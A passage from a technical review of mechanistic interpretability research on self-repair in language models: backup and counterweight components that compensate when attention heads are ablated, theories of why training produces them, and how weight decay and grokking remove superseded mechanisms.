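E = own + γλ

Here own is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. In the intact model λ is 1, so the contribution is own + γ. A direction with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal is removed. A direction with a positive slope, which they call a relay, contributes less because it passes the core's signal on.

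Counterweights can behave very differently. The table shows the fitted contributions, in logits, of two neurons in Mistral. The neuron in layer 31 has own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398, and the one in layer 24 has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093.

| Core's signal | Neuron in layer 31 | Neuron in layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (λ = +1) | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| Removed (λ = 0) | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| Reversed (λ = −1) | 0.01 | 0.19 |

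The neuron in layer 31 opposes the right verdict in the intact model. Its opposition halves when the core's signal is removed and stops only when the signal is reversed. This weaker opposition makes the ablation look less harmful, but the neuron is not a second way of reaching the verdict. The neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.1 logits once the signal is removed. Based on those two values alone, it would look like a dormant backup.

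Most of the counterweights resemble the neuron in layer 31. In Ahmad and colleagues' fitted values, *own* is positive for only about a third of the counterweights and negative for all six with the steepest slopes. The strongest compensation they found therefore comes from weaker opposition, not from replacing what the core did.

### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the weights alone, before running any ablation. They looked for directions whose output most strongly raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", in English or other languages. Of the 81 directions that the core can affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. Because the researchers picked directions with a recognisable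 vocabulary, the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for the models' components in general.

They fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it on new measurements at +½ and −½. The predictions had a median error of 9% of each direction's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. Getting these results required separate own values for true and false statements. With one value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

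The new doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so this success shows that the response is smooth, but not that a straight line describes it best. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a curve through the three original points gave about a sixth. Allowing for curvature changed the slopes by less than their standard errors, so the curvature is small. The response levels off beyond full reversal, so the linear law covers only doses between +1 and −1.

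The weights provide some independent support. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector the core writes matches the vectors the direction reads. In all four models, directions with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But the match does not predict a slope's sign, and it predicts how much a direction contributes in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness. It therefore shows that these directions are wired to the core, but not that the weights fix their slopes.

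In Gemma and Qwen, Ahmad and colleagues also weakened each of the two core neurons separately. At low doses, weakening both changed the other directions by more than the sum of the two separate changes. They attribute the excess to the untouched neuron, which still carries part of the signal when only one is weakened. If so, the core is partly redundant, and the effect of weakening one neuron depends on the state of the other. A slope measured for one neuron alone would then underestimate the effect of weakening both.

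All of this comes from one task, with the verdict measured at a single token. It is an open question whether the law also describes compensation while a model writes a longer answer.

### The heads that move names

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. This is a better check in one respect, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the heads years earlier. Ahmad's team paired each of 300 sentences with a copy in which the two names were swapped. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, and ten of the circuit's heads come late enough in the network to respond.

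Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, was curved at first. This head responds to the name movers largely through 10.7, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the name movers.

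The result is less clear for the backups. Six of the original eight could respond, and four of these had reliable slopes, the steepest being −0.13 for head 11.2. The slopes of the other two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, were indistinguishable from zero. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 had the smallest slopes of all ten heads, and they are also the three that most closely resemble name movers among the six backups that could respond. The evidence that backups are counterweights is therefore weakest for the heads most likely to be true substitutes.

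A head with a flat line here may still respond. E is a total effect, so the head may write more towards "Mary" while later components cancel the increase. The result also depends on how the researchers define the reference values. When they used the definition from the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

### Could head 10.6 only look dormant?

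Head 10.6 is the example that Gong and colleagues give of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution to Mary's lead is 0.07 logits in the intact model and 0.21 after the removal of the name movers. The dose law suggests another way to get these numbers. Suppose that

own = 0.21 and γ = −0.14

With the name movers intact, the head contributes 0.21 − 0.14 = 0.07. With their signal gone, it contributes 0.21. The head would then be copying "Mary" all along, but it would look dormant because the name movers would cancel two thirds of its contribution. This would fit the earlier finding that the name movers' output turns the backups' attention away from "Mary".

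These values of own and γ are only illustrative. Gong and colleagues measured the head's direct contribution after setting all three name movers to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured its total effect while dosing two of them. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for head 10.6, less than a tenth the size of the one assumed here. A straight line fits any two values, so 0.07 and 0.21 can't test the law.

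Intermediate doses can show whether the head acts as a switch or follows the law. If it switched on once less than half of the signal was left, its contribution would stay at 0.07 until that point and then jump to 0.21. If it followed the law, its contribution would rise steadily as the signal fell. The table shows both predictions.

For the last column, Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps, then also ablated a backup head and measured how much further Mary's lead fell. The figures are in logits, averaged over the eight backups.

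| Name movers' output left | Head 10.6 as a line (illustration) | Head 10.6 as a switch (illustration) | Average effect of a backup (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.175 | 0.21 | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.104 |

The measured effect rose by 0.014 or 0.015 logits at every step, with no sign of a threshold. The backups' outputs grew just as evenly in size, by 15% in all, while those of randomly chosen heads hardly changed. These results are some of the best evidence that the backups don't switch on, although the paper reporting them calls these heads dormant.

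However, the average could rise in a straight line even if heads switch on abruptly, because the level of damage at which they do so could differ between heads or between sentences. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted have the same weakness, because each point is an average over hundreds of statements. To rule out abrupt switching, researchers would need to plot one head's response to one sentence as the damage changes in small steps.

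### What "dormant" can mean

"Dormant" can mean that a backup component has no net effect on the intact model's output, or that it doesn't respond to the primary heads until they are badly damaged. Even a perfectly straight line therefore wouldn't settle whether a backup is dormant.

The backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues is dormant only in the first sense. It supplies 1 − q of the answer's signal, where q is the value of the primary path, so it already supplies a quarter when q falls to 0.75. This is the dose law with q in place of λ, own = 1 and γ = −1. A backup can therefore have exactly zero effect in the intact model and still follow the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

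Both accounts allow a component whose contribution is near zero in the intact model and grows as the primary heads weaken. They disagree about whether to call that growth recruitment or release, which depends on the sign of *own*. If *own* is positive, the component has a route to the right answer that doesn't depend on the primary heads, so it should be called a backup even if it has been responding to them all along. If *own* is negative, the ablation releases only opposition to the right answer.

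Calling the backup name movers "dormant" is an exaggeration in either sense. As a group, they already add 0.57 logits to Mary's lead in the intact model. A single head such as 10.6 is closer to dormant because it has little effect on the answer, but it already attends to the right name.

If a component has zero net effect in the intact model but its effect changes steeply as the primary heads weaken, then weakening those heads slightly is enough to reveal it. A switch would stay hidden until the damage crossed a threshold. Nobody has yet shown that a language model contains such a switch.

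### Activity with nothing ablated

Whether a head seems dormant also depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. They also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. This is a drastic change, equivalent to setting every head and MLP layer between the two groups to zero, but it shows that the same input can trigger both groups. The backups can therefore activate without a signal that something has failed. Whatever suppresses them must come from the layers in between, where the name movers add their output.

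Another experiment, by Rushing and Nanda, suggests how a head's output might hold back its own copying. They added the output back into the input that the same head reads. This lowered the direct effect of some heads, and for one in GPT-2 Medium the reduction was proportional to the amount added. If such a head's output also holds back later heads that do the same job, removing it would release them gradually, as the dose law predicts. Other heads reinforced themselves, so this isn't a general rule.

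The path-cut experiment by Gupta and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that backups simply counteract the name-copying heads. When Pythia's copy-suppression heads and backups lost their direct input from the name-copying heads, the copy-suppression heads responded but the backups barely did. A component that directly opposes another should respond when it stops receiving the other's output, so the idea fits the copy-suppression heads but not the backups.

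In GPT-2 Small, the weights suggest a more direct connection. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the name movers write with what each of the ten later heads reads when it computes its queries, which determine where it attends. Heads with a closer match had steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.82). There was no such relation for the keys or for the information the heads copy. But this is weak evidence about the backups in particular, because there were only ten heads and two of them suppress names.

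The path cut therefore counts against one version of the standing-coupling view, in which each backup reads the primary heads and opposes them directly. It doesn't show that the Pythia backups are dormant, because a response that travels through other components can also be gradual. Such a response may be less likely to follow a straight line, since the response of head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small was curved as long as head 10.7 was free to respond in between.

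Patrawala and colleagues (September 2026) provide the broadest evidence that components oppose one another in ordinary operation. They found the partial reversal between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families with nothing ablated. Across about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs had two separate peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so the reversal isn't due to a few unusual texts. If every value below −0.1 counts as a correction, Llama 3.1 8B made roughly 8 to 12 on a typical token.

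The number of corrections depends on the token. A line break averaged 12.4 and the word "sustainability" 7.6, and numbers, dates and punctuation marks generally had among the most. Tokens also had about one more correction for every thousand tokens of preceding context. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

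They tested how a layer responds to small changes in its input by calculating its derivative. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly, which accounted for at least 15% of the variance in its output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the responses clustered around the full cancellation and partial reinforcement already described, and elsewhere they clustered around zero. A dormant backup would also give zero, so the correcting layers in these models are already responding to their predecessors before anyone removes anything.

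This supports the general claim by Ahmad and colleagues that opposition is a normal part of how many transformers work. It is weaker evidence about backups, because Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that whole layers write, not contributions to a right answer, and a layer that removes wrong features is not holding a substitute in reserve. They also found no such reversal in GPT-2, so reversal can't be restraining the backup name movers there.

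## Why would training produce backups?

Language models never lose an attention head in ordinary use, so we would not expect training to prepare them for it. McGrath and colleagues write that this kind of robustness "appears to be a waste of parameters".

Backups that have no effect on the intact model are the hardest to explain. Gradient descent changes each weight during training according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. In the proof by Gong and colleagues, the backup's gradient is zero while the primary path works, so gradient descent could neither build such a head nor maintain it. An explanation must therefore show either that the backup did affect the loss at times during training, or that compensation is a side effect of something else that lowers the loss.

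### Damage during training

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup name movers. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the loss depends on how well the rest works without them, and gradient descent strengthens any head that can compensate for the missing parts.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis. But much of the compensation in Chinchilla came from MLP layers erasing less, so the Pythia models are a better counterexample for backup heads. They were also trained without dropout, and their backup heads still responded to ablation. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 Small. Training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the repair would test its effect directly.

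Dropout may instead discourage one form of compensation, the partial reversal between neighbouring layers. This reversal is missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, because Phi-3, like GPT-2, has it after its attention and MLP layers. They didn't test the idea, and model families differ in many other ways.

McGrath and colleagues propose instead that gradient descent might itself occasionally break a component, which they call "natural dropout". Backups would then be useful only during training. They stress that this is conjecture. Breakages would have to be frequent or long enough for other heads to learn the broken head's job, and they haven't measured how often training breaks a head. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but don't explain how it would lead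 to repair.

### Several heads learning the same task

Spare heads can also form without any damage. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer, attention-only transformers without dropout. Each input showed two labelled handwritten characters, then a third from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the matching label. The labels were random for every input, so the model had to copy the answer from the context instead of memorising it.

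A single induction head in the second layer is enough for this task, but all eight heads there learned to behave like induction heads to some degree. In the trained model, the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference.

To find out whether the extra heads were necessary for learning, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights once for each second-layer head, with only that head active in the layer. Every one of these models learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished model could do without them.

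Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. Gradient descent updates all of them at once, so until one has solved the task, it increases the contribution of any head that helps a little. The head that learned fastest when trained alone also became the strongest in the full model, which is consistent with a race. But the second strongest head was the third slowest when trained alone, so the strongest head may have helped it form.

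This explains why a network would contain several heads that can do the same job, but not why one of them would contribute more after another is removed. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay high even if the remaining heads contribute no more than before. Suppose the right label leads by 10 logits and the strongest head supplies 6 of them. Without that head, the label still leads by 4 and the answer is still correct, so the network would show redundancy without self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the direct contribution of backup head 10.6 triples when the name mover heads are removed.

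### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which would explain such growth. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If an early layer fails, more error remains for later layers to reduce.

A toy model shows how this produces repair. Suppose the right token's logit should be 4 but starts at 0, and each of three layers adds half of the remaining difference.

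| | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Layer 1 ablated | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ablating the first layer removes a direct effect of 2 but lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the later layers restore 75% of the loss. Both later layers already contribute in the intact model, so neither is a dedicated spare. Their response is also gradual. If the first layer adds 1 instead of 2, the second adds 1.5. Gong and colleagues saw a similar steady rise in the backup name movers' effect as they weakened the name movers.

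For tasks like copying a name, Rushing and Nanda imagine that an early component writes a signal that the task needs doing. The first head that can do the task would then do it, and would probably write a second signal that the task is done. If that head is missing, the first signal would remain in the residual stream, where a later head could respond to it.

Two of their experiments fit this account. Some heads contribute less when they read their own output, as expected if that output indicates that the task is done. The backup name movers copy names when given the name movers' input, which would happen if both groups respond to the same signal in their input. Earlier research had also found that models build up their predictions gradually and can remain fairly accurate without their last layer.

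However, this account only partly fits the known backups. It requires a backup to come after the head it replaces, but only two of the eight backup name movers are in a later layer than name mover 10.0. In Pythia, the backups barely changed when they lost their direct input from the name-copying heads, so any "done" signal would have to reach them indirectly. Some heads also reinforce themselves instead of suppressing themselves.

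Rushing and Nanda also give counter-evidence. Induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them don't seem to be repaired. These heads may be so widely needed that the model has dedicated heads for the job. Other tasks, such as the one S-inhibition heads perform in the Mary and John circuit, may be too complex for several layers to repeat.

They describe the observation about induction heads as anecdotal, and their measure of repair would miss much of what previous-token heads do, because those heads mainly pass information to other heads. The observation still fits the results from the small transformers, where several induction heads did the same job at once. Such heads can be redundant without responding to one another.

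### Correcting overconfidence

Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair requires no backup head, because the final normalisation produces it through arithmetic alone. They had at first assumed that models learned to repair themselves. They warn that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into states that no text would produce.

Copy suppression can also produce self-repair as a side effect, because a weaker prediction leaves less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training creates copy suppression heads, and they call all three speculative.

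The first theory is that they prevent overconfidence. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose only two words are possible and the model raises its probability for one of them from 90% to 99%. If that word is correct, the loss falls by about 0.10, but if it is wrong, the loss rises by about 2.30. The change lowers the average loss only if the word is correct more than 96% of the time. Head 10.7 fits this theory because it spreads out GPT-2 Small's predictions, whereas most attention heads make them more concentrated.

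The second theory is that copy-suppression heads correct crude copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to predict repetition too readily. This would explain why the earlier layers continue "All's fair in love and" with "love".

The third theory applies to models like GPT-2 that use the same stored vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next ones. The residual stream starts with the current token's vector, which raises that token's own logit, and a suppression head could cancel this effect. But Pythia uses separate vectors and still has copy-suppression heads, though weaker ones, so this can't be the only reason they form.

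Head 10.7 often fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but all three theories can account for that. To tell the theories apart, McDougall and colleagues suggest examining models saved partway through training. If suppression heads correct crude copying, for example, they should form at about the same time as the heads that copy. They also caution that a head may form for one reason and later reduce the loss mainly in another way.

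### What changes during training

Gupta and colleagues did examine saved models, but to test a related idea. They had already measured the correct name's lead after each layer in Pythia. In the four smaller models, the average lead rose above its final value and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the end. They suspect that suppression corrects this overshoot in smaller models.

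They then measured overshoot and suppression at ten points in the training of four Pythia models, including the 6.9B model. The two broadly developed together, growing in some periods, levelling off or declining in others, and sometimes staying weak. We would expect this if suppression develops to correct overshoot, but the researchers observed training without intervening in it, so something else could drive both.

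The overshoot depends on the measure. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens, instead of with the other name in the sentence, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models. The overshoot is therefore an excess over the other name, not excess confidence in general. It also can't explain the backup heads, because in the 1B model, which has an overshoot, nearly all the compensation came from other attention heads and almost none from weaker suppression.

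The reversal between neighbouring layers also develops during training. Patrawala and colleagues compared seven saved versions of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reversal was absent after 5% of training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle of the network. It then strengthened and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same progression.

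The reversal grew despite weight decay, a training technique that shrinks weights unless the loss keeps them large. This suggests that the reversal helps the model predict text, but Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether it is an efficient solution or a workaround for some limit of the architecture. They propose training models modified to have less reversal and checking whether the loss falls.

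Neither study ablated components in these saved versions to measure how well the rest of the network compensated, so the two studies show when opposition between components develops, but not when self-repair does.

### Recovery from damaged text

Backups would be less puzzling if they helped with faulty input, which models do receive in use. To study how models handle damaged text, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only undamaged sequences. When they then replaced 40% of the numbers, the larger model still predicted the right next number about half the time.

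This shows that a network can tolerate a kind of damage that was absent from its training, but not that backup heads are responsible. A few intact numbers are often enough to reveal the rule behind a regular sequence, so the redundancy may be in the input rather than the network. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged input as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it.

They also ablated at least half of the eight heads in one layer, and sometimes all of them, while the model processed corrupted sequences. On average, accuracy stayed close to its previous level, so recovery did not depend on one small group of heads. But an average over layers can hide a layer that matters, and the experiment did not measure whether later heads increased their contributions. To show that backups help on real input, a study would need to find damaged text on which the primary heads fail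 and the backups compensate.

Garg and Beck also tested five pretrained language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words. They often recovered too, but this is weaker evidence of spontaneous recovery because ordinary training text already contains errors.

Deliberate damage during training had a much larger effect. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, the larger of the small models still reached the same 50% accuracy with 90% of the numbers corrupted, and it performed almost as well as before on clean sequences. By analogy, dropout could strengthen compensation that would also arise without it.

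The backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text with nothing ablated, which is still the best evidence that they have a use. They can affect the loss on such text, so gradient descent can build and maintain them. They look like spares on sentences about Mary and John because other heads do most of the copying there.

### Spares and by-products

The explanations differ on whether the network has a second route to the answer, and on whether training favours that route because it can replace the first.

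| Explanation | Second route to the answer? | Favoured as a replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes | Yes |
| Occasional breakage | Yes | Yes |
| Several heads learning at once | Yes | No, the extra heads speed up learning |
| Iterative inference | Yes | No, later layers refine the answer |
| Correcting overconfidence or overshoot | No | No |
| Final normalisation | No | No |

Of the possible explanations, only dropout and breakage would make training favour backups for their own sake, but backups also form without dropout, and the breakage explanation hasn't been tested. For the backup name movers, a combination of parallel learning and iterative inference seems more plausible. Several heads learn to copy names, and the later ones contribute less when the earlier ones have already copied the name. If so, the backup heads should be partly active in the intact model and respond gradually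 to damage, which is roughly how the backup name movers behave.

This explanation does not predict a backup that is silent on every text. Without damage during training, such a backup would not lower the loss, so gradient descent would not produce it, although a mechanism that was useful earlier in training might survive.

Ablating the primary heads at many points in training could help separate these explanations. If heads learn in parallel, the backups should become able to copy names at about the same time as the primary heads. If temporary failures of primary heads create the backups, their ability to copy names should grow after such a failure.

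## Does training remove a mechanism that another has replaced?

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without changing the model's weights. Training does change the weights, so a mechanism that another has replaced may shrink, turn into something else or stay as it was. Small networks often lose the old mechanism if trained long enough, but short fine-tuning runs may change it very little.

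### What acts on an unused mechanism

Three things can change an unused mechanism. Gradient descent adjusts its weights if that would lower the loss. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Training on other tasks can overwrite the mechanism if those tasks use the same weights.

A mechanism with no net output can still have a gradient. Suppose a component adds u − v to the correct token's logit, and the weights u and v are both 3. The component contributes nothing, but if a higher logit would lower the loss, gradient descent raises u and lowers v, making the contribution positive. Some components that follow the dose law similarly have two terms that nearly cancel in the intact model. The backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues has no gradient only because a single number, b, scales both of its cancelling terms, so they cancel for any value of b.

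The gradient becomes small once another mechanism predicts the right token well. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the right token's logit is the token's probability minus one, so it is −0.5 when the probability is 50% and −0.01 when it is 99%. At 99%, training therefore strengthens any mechanism that raises this logit fifty times more slowly than at 50%, whatever the mechanism currently contributes.

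Weight decay continues regardless. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ is now the decay rate, not the dose. After t steps, a weight with no gradient is

w(t) = w(0)(1 − ηλ)^t

Two illustrative settings show how much the result depends on the training run. In a long pretraining run with η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of the weight remains. With η = 0.000001, the same λ and 10,000 steps, about 99.9% remains after a short run of reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on rewards for its own outputs.

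The same law applies to what a network has stored from a single training step. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) describes a layer as a database that gains entries at each step, and shows that weight decay shrinks every older entry by the same factor. A mechanism's output can fall faster than its weights, because the output often depends on a product of several weights. If two weights both fall to 5% of their original values, their product falls to 0.25% of its original value.

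The formula assumes that the optimiser applies decay separately from the gradient, as AdamW does. In the older combination of Adam and L2 regularisation, the decay is part of the gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients shrink much faster. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared the two in a 30-million-parameter language model. Adam with L2 left 24% of the MLP units nearly unused, and AdamW left 0.9%. The paper points out that the model can reuse such units for a related task, which would overwrite whatever remained of their old function.

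### Clean-up after grokking

The clearest evidence of removal comes from grokking, in which a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it gets the new ones right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer as it groks. They trained it on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right.

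The finished network uses five frequencies to turn each number into angles on a circle, add the angles and read off the answer. Nanda and colleagues could therefore measure this general method separately from memorisation. They removed the five frequencies from the output to see how well the network did on its training pairs by memory alone, and kept only those frequencies to see how well the general method worked.

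For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the general method developed alongside the memorised solution and the network relied less on memory, though its loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or new ones. Performance on new pairs suddenly improved only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

The memorised answers were correct on the training pairs, so training errors can't explain their removal. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, because the sum of the squared weights fell sharply during the clean-up and their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. Their decay was very strong, with a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 1. Over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up, one per pass through the training data, a weight with no gradient would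 have shrunk to about 1% of its value. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same sequence for other algebraic operations and also attributes the removal to weight decay.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a theory of which mechanism training removes. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If two circuits give the same answers on the training data, strengthening one and weakening the other by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged. But shifting towards the more efficient circuit reduces the weight-decay penalty, so training strengthens that circuit and weakens the other.

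Whether the less efficient circuit disappears completely depends on how the penalty grows. In the theory, a circuit of strength s has a penalty proportional to s^(2/κ), where κ is roughly the number of layers whose weights must grow together. Suppose two equally efficient circuits must supply a total strength of 1:

- If κ = 1, one circuit alone costs 1² = 1, while two at half strength cost 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Keeping both is cheaper.
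- If κ = 4, one circuit alone costs 1, while two at half strength cost 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41. Keeping one is cheaper.

Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is 2 or more, the weights that minimise the loss give zero strength to every circuit less efficient than the best one. When κ is below 2, a less efficient circuit keeps a smaller share. With κ = 1.2, for example, a circuit that needs weights twice as large as another circuit's for the same output keeps an eighth of that circuit's strength. Real training may stop long before it minimises the loss.

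The theory also predicts that a replacement can be reversed. Memorising takes more weight with every extra example, while the general method takes the same weight for any number of examples, so memorising should be more efficient on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition from the full set of sums and trained them further on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on the training sums stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking. The general method was already right about every sum in the smaller set, so training can remove a mechanism even when it makes no mistakes on the training data.

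The final accuracy after ungrokking did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because stronger decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Near the critical size, the two circuits can be almost equally efficient. One network got about 55% of new sums right for ten million passes before the general circuit became dominant.

This theory is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it took longer. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits.

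### A strategy that fades while the loss falls

Grokking replaces memorisation with a general method. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the replacement can also go the other way. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. In every sequence, some of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead. To test for in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless.

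In experiments by Singh and colleagues, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. Deeper models lost the ability about as quickly as shallower ones, but wider models lost it more slowly. Singh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning competes for room in the residual stream with a strategy that relies on information stored in the weights.

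Here, moderate L2 regularisation preserved the older strategy, in-context learning, for as long as the researchers trained, and memorisation faded instead. Varma and colleagues think efficiency explains this result too, since copying from the context is a general method. If so, weight decay acts against whichever mechanism needs larger weights to produce the same output, whether older or newer.

These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show what happened to the weights behind in-context learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a smaller network with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It first learned to copy labels with induction heads in its second layer, which relied on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. This strategy was replaced by a hybrid, in which the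 network had memorized which label belonged to a character but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid.

The second layer hardly changed during this shift. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints of the network, those checkpoints behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. The first layer's heads, however, switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Training therefore overwrote the first-layer half of the old mechanism but kept the second-layer half because the new mechanism used it.

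The surviving second layer made in-context learning easy to learn again. On data that only in-context learning can solve, a new network struggled, but a network that started with the second layer from the end of training learned quickly. A second layer from a network trained only on data for the hybrid helped only if it was saved between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. After that, it had probably become too specialised.

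A toy model in the same paper shows why a strategy might disappear once it is no longer needed. Its loss is

L = (L₁ + μ) × L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

L₁ and L₂ measure how far the old and new strategies are from complete. The vectors a and d are the parts that the old and new strategies don't share, and α is the strength of the competition between them. The constant μ means that some loss remains even when the old strategy is perfect.

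When the old strategy is complete, L₁ is zero but μ × L₂ is not, so the new strategy continues to improve. Once the new strategy is also complete, L₂ is zero and the old strategy no longer affects the first term. The competition term then shrinks a towards zero, much as weight decay would. If α were zero, a would have no gradient and the old strategy would remain intact beside the new one, so in this model an unnecessary strategy disappears only if something shrinks it.

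If μ is zero, the strategy that forms faster dominates permanently. Singh and colleagues approximated this in a real network by making the matching character in the context identical to the one the model had to label, which makes copying from the context more reliable. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model either.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived conditions on the training data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. They could also make a full language model rely on either the context or memorised answers by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

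### Heads that change jobs during pretraining

Replacement also happens in ordinary language models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads across ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion parameters per token. All three had induction heads early in training, but only about a third of the heads in the early or final set were in both. OLMo 1B gained induction heads without losing any, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads stopped working as induction heads.

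Those heads took on different functions. Three in Pythia-1B became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of the text. Removing these three early in training lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it. One head in OLMoE instead began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, a step that copying also depends on. Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

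Xu concludes that the attention sinks have left the circuit. But the sinks were removed from models whose current induction heads were working, and removing a dormant backup from those models would have done no harm either. Removing the current heads first would be a better test. The attention sinks are unlikely backups because they would have to redirect most of their attention to help, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they are.

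There is also evidence that mechanisms come to use fewer neurons during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. After the models learned to do this, the mechanism became concentrated in fewer neurons. In two unusual training runs, a setback spread the mechanism out again. In one run, it became concentrated again before training ended. In the other, the model lost much of the ability and relearned it, but training ended before the mechanism had shrunk again.

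### Relearning after removal

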